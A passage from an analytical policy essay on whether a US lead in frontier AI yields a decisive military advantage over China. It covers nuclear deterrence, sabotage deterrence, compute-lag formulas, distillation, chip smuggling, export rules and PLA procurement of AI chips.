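"Everything else" includes weapons, troops, factories and geography, and *a* is the elasticity of military effect with respect to AI capability. An elevenfold lead in AI makes a force 27 percent more effective if *a* is 0.1, and more than three times as effective if *a* is 0.5. The value of *a* surely differs between tasks. It must be close to zero for a detector that already finds every tank its camera can resolve, and it may be high in hacking, where a weaker model can fail outright at a step that a stronger one completes.

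Aschenbrenner avoids the problem by measuring the lead in years of military technology. If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, each year of lead equals ten years of ordinary progress, and a lead of two or three years equals the 20 to 30 years that separated the coalition from Iraq. But a seven-month lead would equal only about six years, and for it to equal 20, military technology would have to advance 34 times as fast as normal. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could still be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because it might be the difference between roughly human-level AI and AI far above that level. This argument depends heavily on the self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues don't yet find.

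### Factories, testing and procurement

Even a brilliant design has to become a weapon that troops can use. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues for the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon points out that an excellent plan for a drone swarm still requires factories, production methods and thousands of small decisions by people with conflicting interests. Armies must then reorganize and train.

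Suppose a missile takes four years to design, three to test, and three to produce and field in large numbers. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the total falls from 10 years to 6.4. The country gets its missile sooner, but a rival seven months behind in AI still has years to notice the program and respond. AI could also shorten testing through better simulation, though engineers must check a simulation against real flights before they can trust it.

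Aschenbrenner answers that AI will also automate the factories. He thinks robots that build more robots could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year and produce billions of drones. But China's manufacturing output is nearly twice that of the United States. Even if American output grew by 30 percent a year and China's by 5 percent, the United States would need more than three years to catch up. It could do that within a lead of several years, but not within one of seven months.

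Amodei also thinks that if the United States and China were equal in AI, China could probably direct more talent and money to military uses, and its industrial base could help it take a commanding lead. This is a reason for the United States to want better models, but it also means that a small American lead in AI might only offset China's industrial advantage.

Cyber weapons need no factory, and an army can install new software on drones it already owns. Fearon concedes that a military could greatly strengthen its conventional operations, at least briefly, if it could find every way the enemy has hacked into its systems and disable the enemy's communications at the same time, but he doesn't know whether this is realistic. A lead of months could most plausibly be decisive in cyber weapons and other software, because they can reach the field before the rival catches up.

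### Nuclear deterrence

China has nuclear weapons, so a decisive advantage over it would have to overcome them. Fearon thinks this is very unlikely. Until 1945, an attacker had to defeat a country's army before it could threaten the country's people. A nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities even while its own army is losing. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. By the same reasoning, neither rapid economic growth nor superior drones would make it safe to invade China.

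The leader would need either a first strike that destroys practically every enemy nuclear weapon or a nearly perfect defense. If it attacks n weapons and destroys each with probability p, the chance of destroying them all is:

p^n

If the chance of stopping each weapon is 99 percent, the chance of stopping all 200 is 13 percent. At 99.9 percent it is still only 82 percent, and a single surviving weapon can destroy a city. These figures assume that the outcomes are independent, but real failures often share a cause, such as a decoy that fools every sensor of the same type.

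Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to solve these problems with better sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage launchers, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Fearon replies that the defender can keep changing the problem by adding decoys, moving its launchers at random, putting missile submarines in large lakes or smuggling bombs into the attacker's country in advance. The attacker also can't rehearse the whole operation, so its leaders would have to trust the AI's estimate without a realistic test, which is a strong objection even if the AI is right.

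But some of these countermeasures take years, and Fearon admits that AI could weaken existing deterrents before states repair them. A leader might also wrongly believe that a first strike would succeed. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whatever the systems can do. A false belief that a rival is close to a disarming strike could start a war.

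Nuclear deterrence also doesn't protect every interest equally. Fearon accepts that better AI could help a country take or defend territory that its opponent considers less than vital, and he mentions AI-assisted targeting in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The American government can therefore reject the idea of a decisive advantage and still want to keep the PLA from getting better at fighting such a war.

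### Theft and sabotage

A rival could skip the research by stealing its results. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that poor security at American laboratories made it almost trivial for China to steal their key algorithms or the trained model. If China stole the newest model on the day it was finished, L would fall to zero and the ratio to 1. China would still need chips to run many copies, so the controls would keep some of their value. Aschenbrenner doubted the controls would be enough, because he expected China to make adequate chips at large scale within a few years.

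The history of the atomic bomb supports his worry about theft. The American monopoly lasted roughly four years, and Soviet spies helped to end it, according to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. The monopoly also didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The United States had few bombs then, so the blockade is limited evidence about a country with superintelligence, but it shows that being the only country with a revolutionary weapon doesn't automatically bring control over a rival.

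Hendrycks and colleagues think a state that saw a rival approaching a strategic monopoly would turn to sabotage. It would start with spying, and could then secretly corrupt a training run, hack a data center's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the building. Each side would know this and hold back. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Burying a data center to protect it from bombs would make construction three to five times slower and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal employees.

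If this deterrence works, no country gains a decisive advantage, and chip controls lose one of the main benefits their defenders expect. Hendrycks and colleagues still want strict controls, largely to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. But the threat may not be credible. A rival has to detect the right project in time and judge that it has become dangerous, though from outside it may look much like ordinary commercial research. Secret sabotage is hard to trace, so it can slow a project without showing anyone what would provoke the next attack. Bombing a data center in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power, which could retaliate. Sabotage is therefore more likely to delay the leading country than to stop it permanently.

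### The diffusion theory of power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that being first matters as much as the argument requires. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he compares three industrial revolutions and argues that the countries that gained most were those that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy. Germany led in chemistry before the First World War, but the United States became the leading industrial power because it had many ordinary engineers who brought machine tools into one industry after another. Japan was ahead in several branches of electronics in the 1980s, but American companies then made wider use of computers.

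Adoption of this kind is slow. American factories took about 40 years after the first power stations opened to get the full benefit of electricity. If AI spreads at a similar pace, a seven-month lead in the best model will hardly matter, and the country with more trained users, better data and institutions more willing to adopt AI will gain more. The Pentagon official who worked much faster with Claude at home than on government systems was describing a failure of adoption, since the department already had frontier models.

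The most direct reply to Ding is that none of the technologies he studied did research. Machine tools helped make other machine tools, but they didn't invent better ones. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations reports that countries such as India and Japan hope that spreading AI will matter at least as much as inventing it. He warns that they may never catch up if advanced models can rapidly improve themselves, though he says superintelligence is not guaranteed. The choice between the two theories therefore depends largely on whether AI becomes able to keep improving itself.

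AI might also speed up its own adoption. It can write software to connect old databases, and it can explain new systems to their users. But it can't easily settle disputes between branches of the armed forces over money and authority, the kind of obstacle Fearon expects to remain.

Ding's theory doesn't clearly count against chip controls, because broad adoption needs chips too. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country's power will depend on both how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China about 15 percent. A country with one-fifth of its rival's computing power could find it hard to put AI agents in every office and factory, even if its best model were equally good. The theory also fits decades of economic rivalry better than a war over Taiwan,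 which the two sides would have to fight with the forces and software they already had.

### Frontier models as makers of narrow weapons

Engineers can use a frontier model to improve a drone without running the model on the drone. The model can label training images, create artificial scenes, write guidance software and test many versions of a small detector. The finished detector still runs on a cheap chip. The choice between frontier models and narrow systems is therefore partly false, because frontier models can help produce narrow systems.

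Labeling shows how much this could save. If a person takes 30 seconds to draw the boxes on one picture, a million pictures take about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work. Suppose a large model draws the boxes instead and a person spends 30 seconds checking one picture in twenty. The human work falls to about 420 hours. With 1,000 tokens per picture and a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, the computation is:

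1,000,000 pictures × 1,000 tokens × 2 × 10^11 FLOP = 2 × 10^20 FLOP

One H100 running at 40 percent of its peak could do this in about six days.

Improving a small detector is also the kind of research AI already does well. Cunningham and colleagues cite developers' test reports in which models generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but often failed at complex debugging. They expect AI to advance fastest on tasks whose results a computer can check quickly. A computer can quickly score a detector on held-out pictures, but engineers still need test flights and reports from the front to find out whether the drone hits a moving truck in fog.

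This weakens the critics' claim that frontier models are irrelevant to the weapons already in use. It only partly restores the case for chip controls, because the work needs few chips and an open-weight model may do much of it well enough. The controls would make a difference if the newest models alone could take over the harder parts, such as designing a new guidance system or adapting one overnight to an enemy's countermeasure. Even then, the model would not supply footage of American ships or build the drones. The country with the larger drone industry, currently China, would get more weapons out of each improvement.

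## How much a compute shortage delays a rival's models

A country short of chips can usually match the capability of a rival's existing model, but later, because the compute needed for a given capability falls every year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. In 2025, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with a fifth of that compute, and V3.2 scores 20 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's capabilities index.

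James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the national-security news site The Cipher Brief that advancing the frontier takes more and more computing power, while the amount needed to match any level of capability already reached falls over time. He expects China to remain a "fast follower" for as long as the United States keeps its lead in compute.

### A formula for the lag

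Suppose the leader trains a model with R times as much compute as the follower has, and the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of E each year. After t years, the follower needs only 1/E^t of what the leader used. It can build an equal model once E^t has grown to R, which gives:

lag in years = ln(R) / ln(E)

The table shows the result for tenfold and sixteenfold compute advantages. The sixteenfold figure is an estimate of the US advantage in training compute by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favors tighter controls.

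| Yearly efficiency gain (E) | Lag if R = 10 | Lag if R = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 1.2 years |
| 60 | 7 months | 8 months |

Estimates of E vary widely. It is about 3 in the older figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, and 10 in a 2026 estimate covering every stage of development. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives efficiency gains of about 400 percent a year, or an E of 5. Ball adds that computing also gets cheaper, so a capability costs about a tenth as much after 12 months. The E of 60 in the last row is far above all of these estimates. That row mainly shows how fast methods would have to improve for efficiency alone to produce a lag of seven months.

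The lag depends on the logarithm of R, so each halving of the follower's compute adds the same amount of time rather than doubling the lag. It adds about 7.6 months if E is 3 and 3.6 months if E is 10. The lag is finite for any value of R.

The formula also assumes that the follower's own compute stays fixed, which is unrealistic. If it grows by a factor of G each year, the follower catches up from both directions:

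lag in years = ln(R) / ln(E × G)

With R at 16, E at 3 and compute growing fourfold a year, the lag falls from 2.5 years to 13 months. The formula also assumes that the follower learns of each new method as soon as the leader does, and that the method saves as much in a small training run as in a large one. If some methods help mainly in large runs, as one estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' paper suggests, a follower with little compute falls further behind than the formula predicts.

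### Observed lags

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. IFP estimates a lag of 6.5 months for 2026.

Other published estimates of the lag are shorter, partly because they track open-weight models rather than Chinese models. In October 2025 Epoch AI put open-weight models three months behind the most capable models, and in May 2026 it put them four months behind closed models. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but these comparisons also include American open-weight models and leave out the models that Chinese companies such as Alibaba keep closed.

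In October 2026 Epoch AI published a gap of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. That figure covers only cyber ability, according to Epoch's *Open-weight models*, but Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* presents it as a gap in overall intelligence. The article also projects that China's lag could grow to nine months as American rules and companies cut off access to rented chips and to American models' answers. It gives no calculation, so the projection is best read as an informed guess.

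Public benchmarks probably understate a rival's lag somewhat, since developers can prepare a model for tests they have already seen. CAISI's test of five fields put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier. A general lag of six to eight months fits most of the evidence from 2026.

In *United States vs China*, Shayne Heffernan (2026) reports that IFP would expect the compute gap to cause a lag of about 13 months if Chinese developers did not copy from American models. That is far less than the 2.5 years in the table for a sixteenfold gap and an E of 3. Growth in China's own compute accounts for much of the difference. Heffernan's summary is second-hand and doesn't explain the method, but the formula also gives 13 months for a sixteenfold gap if E × G is about 13. This would be the case if better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year (E) and China's training compute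 grew a little more than fourfold a year (G).

Comparisons of single models show even smaller penalties for using less compute. Epoch estimates that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek used about an eighth as much to train the version of R1 it released three months later, and the two models score the same on Epoch's index. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 is a more extreme case. It came out less than seven months after xAI's Grok 4 and scored slightly higher with about 1/86 of the compute. Efficiency alone could explain that result only if E exceeded 3,000.

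These comparisons exaggerate what the follower achieved. Epoch labels its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative. GPT-5 scored higher a month later with roughly an eighth of Grok 4's compute, so xAI may have used its chips poorly. The estimates also cover only the training of the finished model, leaving out failed experiments and any compute that another company spent on a model whose answers went into the training data.

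### Distillation and shared methods

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This saves the most compute on hard problems, where the developer can rely on its rival's compute for much of the search for correct solutions. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer's own model solves a programming problem once in 100 tries, and each try takes 10,000 tokens. It generates a million tokens, on average, for each correct solution it can learn from. A stronger model that succeeds half the time needs only 20,000.

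Heffernan says IFP thinks distillation recovers about half of the 13-month lag. Chinese officials reject the American accusations, and some outside observers doubt that the effect is that large. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that the Chinese laboratories' pace is "really not a distillation story". It notes that the GLM-5.3 model matches or beats leading American models on some coding benchmarks with only about 750 billion parameters, a third as many as Kimi K3. Strong benchmark scores fit either explanation, because they don't show where the training data came from.

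American developers now hide more of their models' step-by-step reasoning, and Anthropic described new defenses against distillation in October 2026. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with such measures. If Chinese models keep pace for another year anyway, IFP has overestimated the effect of distillation. A slowdown would be hard to attribute to these defenses alone, because the United States restricted rented chips at almost the same time.

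Distillation can bring a follower close to the best model it can query, but not much further, and it doesn't work on a model the leader keeps in-house. A developer that used its strongest model only for its own research would therefore widen its lead even if the chip rules didn't change.

Other methods spread openly through papers, published models and researchers who change jobs. One is the mixture of experts, a widely used design in which only part of the network processes each token. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token, so it needs about a tenth of the arithmetic of a model that uses them all. DeepSeek's models use the same design. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips, and its engineers reworked their software to reduce the time lost to those slower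 links.

According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, DeepSeek said it had trained the model behind its breakthrough for about $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions. The $6 million covers the final training run but not the experiments before it. Critics of export controls argue that a shortage of chips forced Chinese engineers to become this efficient. They may be right, but DeepSeek published much of its work, so American developers could use the same methods with many more chips. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, told The Cipher Brief that efficiency and compute "aren't substitutes at the frontier". He thinks training the next generation of models takes both.

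### Where China's compute comes from

Analysts measure national supplies of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same total peak rate of arithmetic. The unit does not account for memory or software, which also affect how useful a chip is. IFP estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents and will have 8.8 million in 2027, with American-designed chips making up about 65 percent of the 2027 total. These figures come from ServerNews, a Russian technology site, which relayed a South China Morning Post report on IFP's study.

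Chinese figures are similar in size. 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper, reports a Chinese official's count of 2,592 exaflops (quintillions of operations per second) at the end of September 2026. *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives an industry estimate of 2,576.5 exaflops for the year. If both figures count 16-bit operations, each equals about 2.6 million H100s. Neither report specifies the type of operation, and a count of computing power inside China would leave out chips rented abroad.

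According to Hindustan Times, IFP attributes nearly a quarter of China's compute supply to chips rented in other countries (remote access) and another fifth to smuggling. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rented chips at about a fifth of the total. It estimates that they make up a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, of the compute that developers can use to train the most advanced models. This share is higher because rented chips sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

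| Source of compute | IFP's estimate for 2026 | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | Nearly a quarter, or about 1 million H100-equivalents | A fifth of all compute and a third of frontier compute (ChinaTalk) |
| Smuggled | A fifth, or about 0.9 million | 660,000 by the end of 2025, about a third of the total then (Epoch AI) |
| Legal imports and Chinese chips | The remainder, or about 2.7 million | – |

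The smuggling estimate is the least certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to reach an estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The first method starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then assumes that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light and makes deductions for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the volume each one handles. Two alleged cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the chips counted in the first method, and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

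Chinese companies were known to rent compute, but the amount was hard to measure. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that large cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers had reserved much of the resulting compute in contracts of five to seven years. Cassia King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, wrote that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's AI compute by more than 60 percent. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with more than a third of it rented. ChinaTalk's November estimate of a fifth comes from a new model, so the drop doesn't mean that Chinese companies were renting less.

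Chinese factories add much less computing power than their government would like. Huawei designs China's most powerful AI chips, the Ascend series, and state-backed SMIC manufactures them. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that Huawei would produce about 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even if it at least doubled its chip output every year. The percentage falls because Nvidia's output grows faster and its chips improve faster. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs a quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, about half as many as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, David Feith says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

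SMIC can't buy the machines it needs to make chips much more advanced than 7-nanometer ones, but SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimates that it could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if it used all of its advanced capacity for them. The tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that feed data to an AI processor. CXMT, a Chinese memory company, has begun to make a generation of it that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of the output is usable. If CXMT solves that problem, Chinese production could rise quickly.

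UBS, a Swiss bank, expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. China could still face a severe shortage, since domestic companies can dominate a market that foreign sellers can't enter. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concluded in 2025 that controls could "at best slow and disrupt" both smuggling and Huawei's progress. The ratio of American to Chinese compute, R, could still increase in the meantime. If China had only its own chips, a fall in Chinese output from 5 to 2 percent of Nvidia's would multiply R by 2.5 and add about four months to the lag at an E × G of 13.

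The controls account for only part of the ratio. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese AI companies lack capital as well as compute. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections that five American companies will spend $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, and four Chinese companies will spend $102 billion. If both groups could buy the same chips at the same prices, the American companies would still get about 7.5 times as many. At an E × G of 13, a 7.5-fold gap gives a lag of about nine months and a sixteenfold gap gives 13 months, so the controls would account for only the four-month difference. Their effect is probably larger than that, because Chinese companies would surely spend more if they could buy better chips.

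Stricter enforcement could raise the ratio further. The Institute for Progress estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. By the same calculation, that would mean a lag of 14 to 18 months, before accounting for distillation.

### The first weeks after the November 2026 rule

ChinaTalk modeled how much the remote-access rule of November 16, 2026, would delay China in reaching each level of frontier compute. It estimated a delay of a little over a month by the end of 2028 for every 10 percent of China's rented compute that the rule stops. Its headline figure of six months is a delay in compute, and ChinaTalk expects a smaller effect on the models themselves.

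The lag formula can be used to estimate roughly how much losing rented chips would delay China. These chips make up a third of its frontier compute, so losing all of them would make R 1.5 times as large. That would add about two months to the lag if E × G is 13, or about four if E is 3 and China's compute stops growing. A lag of 6.5 months would then become 8.5 to 11, so the nine-month projection is reasonable if the government enforces the rule strictly.

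Strict enforcement of the rule is uncertain. DayOne runs the two largest data centers for Chinese tenants in Johor, Malaysia, and gets 69 percent of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance could say that much of its demand falls under the rule's exemption for recommender systems. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that some Chinese companies are also exploring data centers in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China, although large clusters would be hard to find.

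Chinese executives have begun to describe the effects of the shortage, but this is early evidence. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come late. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects his company's compute shortage to get worse over the next two years, and says Alibaba is training the next generation of its Qwen models on its own chips. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that Z.ai had postponed releases.

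In The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, called the new rule and the measures against distillation together a "total lockdown" in the short term. Jia Zijian, the founder of an educational software company, has seen very little effect on firms like his. He said few of them train models, and those that do don't need the most powerful chips.

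None of this evidence measures a delay yet. Existing data centers have ninety days, ending in February 2027, to get licenses, so many Chinese customers could still be using the chips they already rented. A model released this winter also reflects compute its developer used months earlier. Executives also have an interest in what they tell investors, because blaming a foreign rule helps excuse a late product, and saying that Alibaba trains on its own chips promotes those chips.

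A compute shortage will probably hurt some Chinese companies more than others. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips, and they get priority access to the best Chinese ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai have neither advantage, and they lose money, so they need to keep releasing new models to attract investors. These smaller companies have released several of China's strongest open-weight models. If one of them failed, China's lag could grow by more than an estimate based on the country's total compute would suggest.

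DeepSeek's next flagship model, V5, should be more informative than any executive's statement. People familiar with the work say DeepSeek is training it on Huawei's Ascend chips. Chinese companies have mostly used domestic chips to run models and preferred Nvidia's for training, where thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. If V5 is close to the frontier when it comes out, Chinese chips can support large-scale training, and their number will matter more than their quality. A long delay or a weak model would suggest that China still depends on Nvidia for training.

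### Running models as well as training them

A country also needs chips to run the models it has trained. Suppose an AI agent writes 100 tokens a second, using a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The agent needs 2 × 10^13 operations a second. If an H100 reaches 10 percent of its peak speed when generating text, it can run about five such agents at once. A country with a million H100s could then run 5 million agents, and one with 16 million could run 80 million.

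The number of copies of a model that a country can run is proportional to its compute for inference, while the delay in training depends only on the logarithm of the ratio between the two countries' compute. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's model after seven months and still have only a sixteenth as many agents doing research, writing software or searching for flaws in networks. Better methods reduce the compute each copy needs, but they do so for both countries.

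Distillation and theft don't solve this problem, because a stolen model needs as many chips to run as the original. ChinaTalk makes this point about the 2026 rule, whose threshold is low enough to cover large inference services as well as training runs. ChinaTalk equates a cluster at that threshold to roughly 760 H100s, which could run fewer than 4,000 agents at the rates above. Feith also says the ability to deploy powerful systems depends on large quantities of advanced chips. Defenders of the controls have good reason to stress inference now, because the small gap between American and Chinese benchmark scores makes the case from training alone look weak.

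Signs of an inference shortage appeared in China before the rule. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand nearly filled its servers, and the company stopped accepting new subscribers while it added capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. Chips can't run experiments while they are serving customers, so a popular model can slow work on the next one. A Chinese official cited by 24 Chasa expects inference to take up 85 percent of the country's AI computing capacity by 2030.

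Inference is also easier than training to move to Chinese chips. Serving many users can be split into separate jobs that each need one chip or a small group, so slow links between large numbers of chips matter less. If Huawei gets enough memory, it could relieve a shortage of inference before it can replace Nvidia in training. The benefit would also depend on demand. A companion analysis by ChinaTalk, which starts from uses rather than supply, estimates that Chinese businesses are the largest source of demand for inference, at about 40 percent of the American level. That figure is a guess, because companies in both countries disclose little about it.

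Outside China, the controls do much less to limit the use of Chinese models. Sam Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services help those models spread. A company in Brazil or Germany can run the open weights of Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips that it buys or rents legally. Chinese developers can therefore gain users abroad without using China's own compute, but those chips don't increase the number of copies China itself can run.

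## How the Chinese military obtains AI and what a chip shortage would change

The PLA gets advanced AI by buying chips for its own computers and by adopting models that civilian companies have trained. A national chip shortage affects these two routes differently, because a military can buy a few servers even when chips are scarce, but only a developer with thousands of chips can train a strong model.

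Most of the public evidence comes from requests for proposals, in which a military unit describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. The PLA publishes many of them, partly to reach companies that have never worked for it, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has collected them for years. For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Most of those they studied closely had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and they found none for a major weapons system. They think the PLA is experimenting cheaply to find out what works.

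### Chips for the PLA's own computers

For its 2022 report *Silicon Twist*, CSET searched 66,000 purchase records from 2020 and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips. American companies such as Nvidia and Intel had designed nearly all of the chips, and CSET found no public order for a high-end Chinese AI chip. This matches the Georgetown evidence that Allen used to defend the controls. Probably none of the 97 chips needed an export license at the time, and none of the seven sellers was on a US blacklist. CSET advised against a complete embargo and recommended controls based on a chip's technical features, which the United States adopted in October 2022.

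The requests continued after the controls began. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) reports hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which probably means how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. The laboratory planned to use the language models DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. A July 2025 request was for a server with H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. A year earlier, a PLA unit had tried to rent supercomputer time from a supplier that could provide V100s or A100s, the two generations before the H100.

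Sixteen H100s are far too few to train a frontier model. Running at 40 percent of their peak, they would need about 21 years to perform the computation that DeepSeek used to train V3.2. But adapting a finished model takes much less. Suppose the laboratory trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of its own reports and measurements. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, three times as many as inference:

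6 × 70 billion parameters × 100 million tokens = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP

Sixteen H100s could finish this in under two hours, so a small purchase of chips can be very useful to a laboratory that gets its original model from someone else. The original model here may be partly American, because DeepSeek-70B is probably the version of Meta's open-weight Llama model that DeepSeek retrained on answers from its own, larger R1.

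*PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, describes more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of them name a specific model of AI chip. The A100 appears in 177 records and the H100 in 58. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 linked computers at the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on a US blacklist since 2015. WireScreen's announcement doesn't specify the chips, but if each computer held eight AI chips, the cluster would have about 3,800.

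Purchases by individual units are usually much smaller. Thubron notes in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* that many records are for a single server with eight chips, or for rented computing. According to NDTV's *How China Is Already Using Nvidia's Powerful H200 AI Chips*, the PLA's Air Force Medical University asked for eight H200s to train a medical language model. A cyber unit wanted A100 servers to run hashcat, a password-cracking program that uses no AI model and also works well on gaming graphics cards.

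Such small orders are hard to stop. If the United States had prevented 99 percent of the chip smuggling that Epoch AI estimates took place by the end of 2025, the remaining 6,600 H100-equivalents would still have covered more than 400 orders of sixteen chips each. The PLA can also rent chips already in China, which involves no new shipment for customs officers to intercept. WireScreen found that the PLA's logistics force had signed a $2.8 million agreement for GPU time with Paratera, a Chinese computing company.

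The controls still cause the PLA some trouble. WireScreen found failed tenders, shortages among suppliers and sellers who hid behind shell companies. John Costello, who wrote the study, said the military took about a year to adapt and lowered some of its technical requirements, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). A year's delay is a real setback for a weapons laboratory, but the PLA may not face another now that it has new suppliers.

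### From a request to a working system

A company that wins a bid may fail to deliver, the system it delivers may not work, and the PLA may never use a working system outside a laboratory. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the requests which projects produced something the PLA adopted.

Costello made a stronger claim, that WireScreen's data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. But The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* notes that the same records don't show whether restricted chips ever reached the PLA. The New York Times adds that they document suppliers' agreements to deliver, but not the final delivery.

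Some deliveries very probably happened. In 2024 the US Commerce Department blacklisted Sitonholy, a former Nvidia partner that had won a bid to supply a PLA cyber unit, for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernization. There is also evidence that universities doing military research completed purchases. *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* (Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters) reports that the Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites, bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025.

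Nobody can calculate from these records how many chips the PLA has. A unit may repost a failed tender, so one need can appear twice, and secret purchases don't appear at all. The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) identified at least 23 companies on Nvidia's list of Chinese partners that had won bids to supply blacklisted institutions or other military-linked buyers since 2022. The average contract was worth about $250,000, enough for at most one server with eight H100s, and not every deal included Nvidia products. McFaul and Bresnick promised fuller studies of the PLA's requests for chips and language models, but these were not among CSET's newest reports in early October 2026.

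### Jensen Huang's claim

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, and that China doesn't need them to build its military.

The procurement documents contradict the claim about trust, at least for some units. WireScreen found that military buyers often wanted Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the purchase looked domestic. Other units follow the official preference for domestic technology, and many documents in CSET's collection require Chinese technology. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025) describes a private company, 100 Trust, that has sold computers based mainly on Huawei chips to the PLA and other defense customers, in contracts worth tens of millions of yuan.

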